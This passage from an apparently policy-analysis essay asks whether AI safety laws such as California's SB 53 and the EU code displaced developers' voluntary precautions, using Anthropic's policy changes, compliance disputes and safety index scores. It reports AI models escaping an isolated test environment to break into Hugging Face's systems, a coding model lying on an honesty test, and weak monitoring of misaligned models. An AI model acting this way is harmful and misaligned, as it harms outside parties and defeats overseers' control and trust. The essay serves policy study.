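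Counting harm to consumers doesn't always justify more safety training either. In Tsoy's model, safer AI is cheaper to use, so firms sell more. If some accidents happen no matter how well a firm trains its AI, higher sales lead to more of them. This resembles the rebound effect in energy use, and it matters most when training can prevent only a small part of the harm.

Some developers may take precautions against catastrophe because their founders or staff care about it, even if buyers don't. None of the three models includes this motive, but it could lead to the same free-riding. A provider that cares only about how safe the final product is may do less once the law obliges downstream firms to make it safe. But a floor on those firms gives the provider little reason to neglect decisions it knows only it can make, such as what goes into the original training and whether to release a dangerous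 model at all.

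## What AI developers did when safety laws arrived

Governments began imposing safety duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models in 2025. Many of these companies had already published voluntary safety frameworks, so their record should give some idea of whether a law displaces voluntary precaution. But most of the new laws require each company to write its own safety rules and follow them, whereas in theoretical models of AI developers the law sets a level of safety. A company can therefore respond by changing its precautions, or by changing only what it promises.

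### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), it covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. They must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change.

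All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must not punish employees who report risks. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Companies can comply by signing a code of practice. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what a signatory has to write. The company must always analyse four risks: large cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, it defines tiers of danger, including at least one beyond what its models can do today, and the safeguards each tier requires. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The company chooses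 the tiers and safeguards, but the code requires the framework as a whole to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

Three other measures came too late to affect most of the record so far, except where developers acted in anticipation. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois adds annual independent audits, which no US state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

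| Rule | Start | Main duties | Who sets the level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | Assess and limit four named risks | The developer, subject to the "state-of-the-art" test |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, report incidents | The developer |
| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 | Internal safety team, outside auditor | Minimum standards for internal controls due in January 2027 |
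| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents | The developer |
| Illinois audit law | January 2027, audits from 2028 | As in California, plus annual audits | The developer |

### A floor that the developer writes itself

Under SB 53, a company that violates its own framework breaks the law, so each promise it adds increases its legal risk and gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests before most releases but only six when a rival is about to overtake it. It can promise ten in a voluntary policy, because breaking that promise would cause only some embarrassment. If the promise is legally binding, it is safer to promise only six.

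The framework then looks 40 percent weaker, although the developer may run as many tests as before. The developer may even run more, if it would otherwise have cut the number to four in an emergency.

A floor of this kind usually doesn't constrain a company at first, because the company sets it at or below what it expects to do. It matters only if competition later pushes the company to do less. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued for the law on these grounds, saying that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. But SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework, so it can still drop commitments openly.

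Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, which monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises. He said the legal minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The fine by itself gives companies little reason to promise less. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article about the Midas Project's findings, puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A public finding that the company had broken a safety law could cost it far more in lawsuits and lost customers.

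Companies also take less legal risk by staying silent than by making a bold claim. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but only encourages disclosures that match or exceed best practice. In the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant considered the penalty for false statements worthwhile if companies also have to describe the risks in enough detail. Without that requirement, the penalty could lead companies to say less.

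The European code is harder to satisfy with a modest framework, because the required standard rises as the best companies improve. But if a developer invents a costly precaution, the code may end up requiring every developer, including the inventor, to adopt it. That could discourage a developer from inventing precautions, or encourage it if the requirement would burden its rivals more.

### Anthropic's two documents

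Anthropic published the first voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In December 2025, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. The company said the older policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond legal requirements.

Gallagher calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, because the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic is therefore legally bound by the framework's vague promises but not by the detailed ones in its voluntary policy.

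The compliance framework, however, covers more kinds of risk. Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that two months later, a new version of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations. The law may therefore be why Anthropic still officially covers some risks that its voluntary policy no longer does.

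Anthropic also has an innocent reason for having two documents. It says it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the risks it considers most important. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53's definition starts at about 50 deaths or serious injuries. But that doesn't explain why the compliance framework lacks binding safeguards, since the company could have written the same safeguards into both documents.

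Splitting the documents didn't in itself reduce any precaution, just as the firm in the earlier example carried out five inspections both before and after the law required three of them. Any crowding out would show up in what happened to the voluntary policy afterwards.

### The end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the necessary safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

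Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had concluded that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

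Anthropic argued that it couldn't keep its promise while the law left its competitors free to go ahead. This is almost the opposite of crowding out, where the argument would be that the law had made the promise unnecessary.

Anthropic has kept part of the promise, with conditions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay a highly capable model until it can show that the risk is contained, but only if it has a clear lead. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it must match those safeguards or wait. Han and colleagues' model of a race between two developers includes a similar pledge, which takes effect only if the rival commits too. The pledge works in their model because cheating is penalized, but Anthropic's policy has no such penalty.

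Anthropic's lobbying is consistent with its explanation. In June 2026 it proposed binding duties on the largest developers, enforced by a government agency (Anthropic, 2026). But a company that already does much of what a law would require also gains when its rivals have to do the same.

It is harder to say how much precaution was lost. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard. The protections it had activated in May 2025 against chemical and biological weapons remained. The company also began publishing regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models, including some models it uses only internally.

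The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause, but they think dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation.

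A company's stated reasons may be incomplete. In India, a charity law probably reduced the reputational value of giving. A safety law could likewise reduce the reputational value of a safety promise, but no company would give this as its reason. SB 53 may also have made the pause commitment legally risky, since a promise a company doesn't expect to keep could count as misleading. Anthropic's public documents can't rule out either explanation.

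They do show that some commitments became weaker before California passed the law.

| Date of new version | Less demanding | More demanding |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for models that help states develop weapons |
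| May 2025 | Current security standard excludes more kinds of insider threat | |
| *September 2025* | *California passes SB 53* | |
| February 2026 | No pause commitment, stronger security only a recommendation | Risk Reports, public list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic's oversight trust can request outside reviews |
| July 2026 | Fewer employees see fully unredacted Risk Reports | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report |

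The policy was being both strengthened and weakened all along, so a weaker commitment after January 2026 isn't necessarily an effect of the law. But the largest retreat came after that date, and the table can't show what Anthropic would have done if SB 53 had failed.

### Disputes over what companies had promised

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards at this rating to protect against the model deceiving people or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

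OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework requires these safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range independence, so it had relied on indirect tests and expert judgment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating.

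Whichever reading is correct, the ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence it would not have had under a precise rule. A law that punishes violations gives companies a reason to avoid the measurable thresholds that critics of safety frameworks usually ask for.

Google faced a similar complaint that month. In its framework, it promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which the model Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe. A week later, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

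The clearest mismatch between what a developer promised and what it did came before SB 53. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. One week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Developers were already stretching their own rules when only their reputation was at stake, so similar cases after the law took effect in January 2026 are weak evidence that it made them less careful.

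### After a visible failure

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped from an environment that should have been isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

SB 53 had been in force for half a year. It requires large developers to describe how they govern the internal use of their models, but doesn't specify how closely they must monitor tests. The incident shows that the legal minimum was too low to prevent such a failure. The incident would be evidence of crowding out only if OpenAI had monitored its tests more carefully before the law.

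The reaction went well beyond SB 53. Fifteen state attorneys general, none from California, sent OpenAI a letter on August 3 through the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They told the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run one safely. They also warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, which applied long before any state regulated advanced AI.

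Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI said that its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 did not require the pause or the delays, so voluntary precaution rose while a mandate was in force. However, the obvious cause is the incident and its consequences, not the mandate.

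Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

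The "moat" argument depends on whom the new rules would cover. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, so unless California lowered that threshold, the rules would exempt small companies and mainly affect OpenAI's large competitors. OpenAI has already paid for better monitoring, so it would lose little from a rule requiring those competitors to pay for it too.

The proposal could still be good for safety even with that motive. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, firms can benefit from a strict rule because it commits all of them to precautions that none would take alone. OpenAI would make much the same public statements whether it wanted to burden its rivals, keep its own precautions affordable or repair its reputation.

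Pressure from existing law kept growing. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, official investigations were expanding just as companies began to adopt the White House's self-regulatory framework.

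In mid-November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal concept that doesn't depend on a company's safety framework. If such suits succeed, developers will have a reason to do more than their frameworks promise, as in Shavell's model of liability above a regulatory floor.

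### Safety scores before and after

Counting frameworks shows little about how developers responded to the law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025. METR still listed twelve that autumn, and Williams and Freund give the same total for early 2026. So companies didn't withdraw their frameworks when the law arrived, but not many new ones appeared.

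The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, tries to measure quality by asking a panel of experts to grade companies from F (0 points) to A (4 points). The table compares the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which uses evidence up to November 2025, with its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026.

| Developer | Overall score, 2025 | Overall score, 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
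|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ → B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ → C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ → C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ → C− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ → D |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− → D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | F → D− |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F → F |

The three leading companies' scores barely changed. The average score of the five American developers fell by 0.08 points, but excluding xAI it rose by 0.03. The average for the three Chinese developers at the bottom of the table fell by 0.30 points. If the Chinese developers are treated as a control group, the American companies did about 0.2 points better than expected, the opposite of what crowding out predicts.

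But they are a poor control group because they operate under Chinese regulation and none of them has published a full safety framework. The index also changed between the two editions. It added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and its panel lost two members and gained one.

Among the American companies, the largest changes were in the scores of xAI, which fell by 0.52, and Meta, which rose by 0.22. These changes may partly reflect how much the companies disclosed. The institute sends each company a survey, which xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, while Meta did the reverse.

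The 2025 edition is also an imperfect baseline. Its evidence runs to November 8, more than a month after California passed SB 53 and three months after the EU's rules began to apply. Companies that prepared early would already have changed their behaviour, so the comparison would miss part of the rules' effect.

The reviewers' comments are more informative than the scores. As legal deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks, which SB 53 requires. Over the same period, the index reports, all but xAI weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. SB 53 doesn't require such pledges.

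The French developer Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time in 2026, came last with 0.33 points. It had no published framework, despite being based in the EU. But the European code calls for published summaries only where necessary, so a company can comply without publishing much.

All these measures rely heavily on what companies say about themselves, though an outside review can show more of what they do. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of the company's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the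 public evidence suggested.

The review shows that a company can score well for its written policies while its monitoring is mediocre. By itself, it can't show whether the monitoring got better or worse after SB 53. METR had also reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025, before the law took effect, but the company's models had become much more capable by the second review, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the law's effect. Anthropic also opened its report to METR voluntarily for the 2026 review. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an independent audit.

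### Crowding out or competition?

Either legal compliance or competition could explain the fuller documents and weaker pledges. Compliance could displace other precautions because a safety team that spends its time on mandatory reports has less time for everything else. Under competition, companies would write the documents because the law required them and drop the pledges because their rivals were moving fast.

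The timing makes competition a likelier explanation than the law for these clauses. In April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Anthropic's escape clause was even older. A law can influence companies before it passes, but it is hard to see why the prospect of a disclosure law would lead them to make their safeguards depend on their competitors.

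The content of the changes supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. A mandate is most likely to displace a precaution it makes redundant, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to pause. The European code could have made the pledges partly redundant, because its signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. But Meta, which the Future of Life Institute was still urging to sign the code in December 2025, weakened its pledge too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

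The pledges also became harder to keep as models improved. In 2023, developers gave up almost nothing by promising to pause at some distant level of capability, but by 2026 models were approaching those levels. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said the old version had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models weren't yet dangerous, but didn't think the company had given in to it. Pledges of this kind would probably have weakened around this time with or without a law.

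Voluntary precaution may have declined more because companies expected too little regulation than because they expected too much. Companies sometimes take precautions to head off a law, and that motive fades if strict laws become unlikely. In March 2026, the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the 2026 index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. If so, the law didn't cause the decline, though it was too weak to make up for it.

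SB 53 probably affected how companies word their promises. Anthropic kept its detailed safeguards out of the document that binds it, and OpenAI defended itself by pointing to ambiguity. This crowds out written commitments. Whether it also reduces precaution depends on how much those commitments had constrained the companies. Williams and Freund's doubts about the pause suggest that at least one commitment hadn't constrained much.

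Better evidence will be hard to get. Researchers could compare child-care centres across states, but an AI developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so a law in California also changes its behaviour in Texas. Comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold would help, but very few companies are close to it.

Researchers would also need to measure effort directly, for example by the number of tests before each release, the time allowed for them, or the share of staff and computing power assigned to safety. Companies rarely publish such figures. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could produce some of them, but researchers would still need records from before 2026 for comparison.
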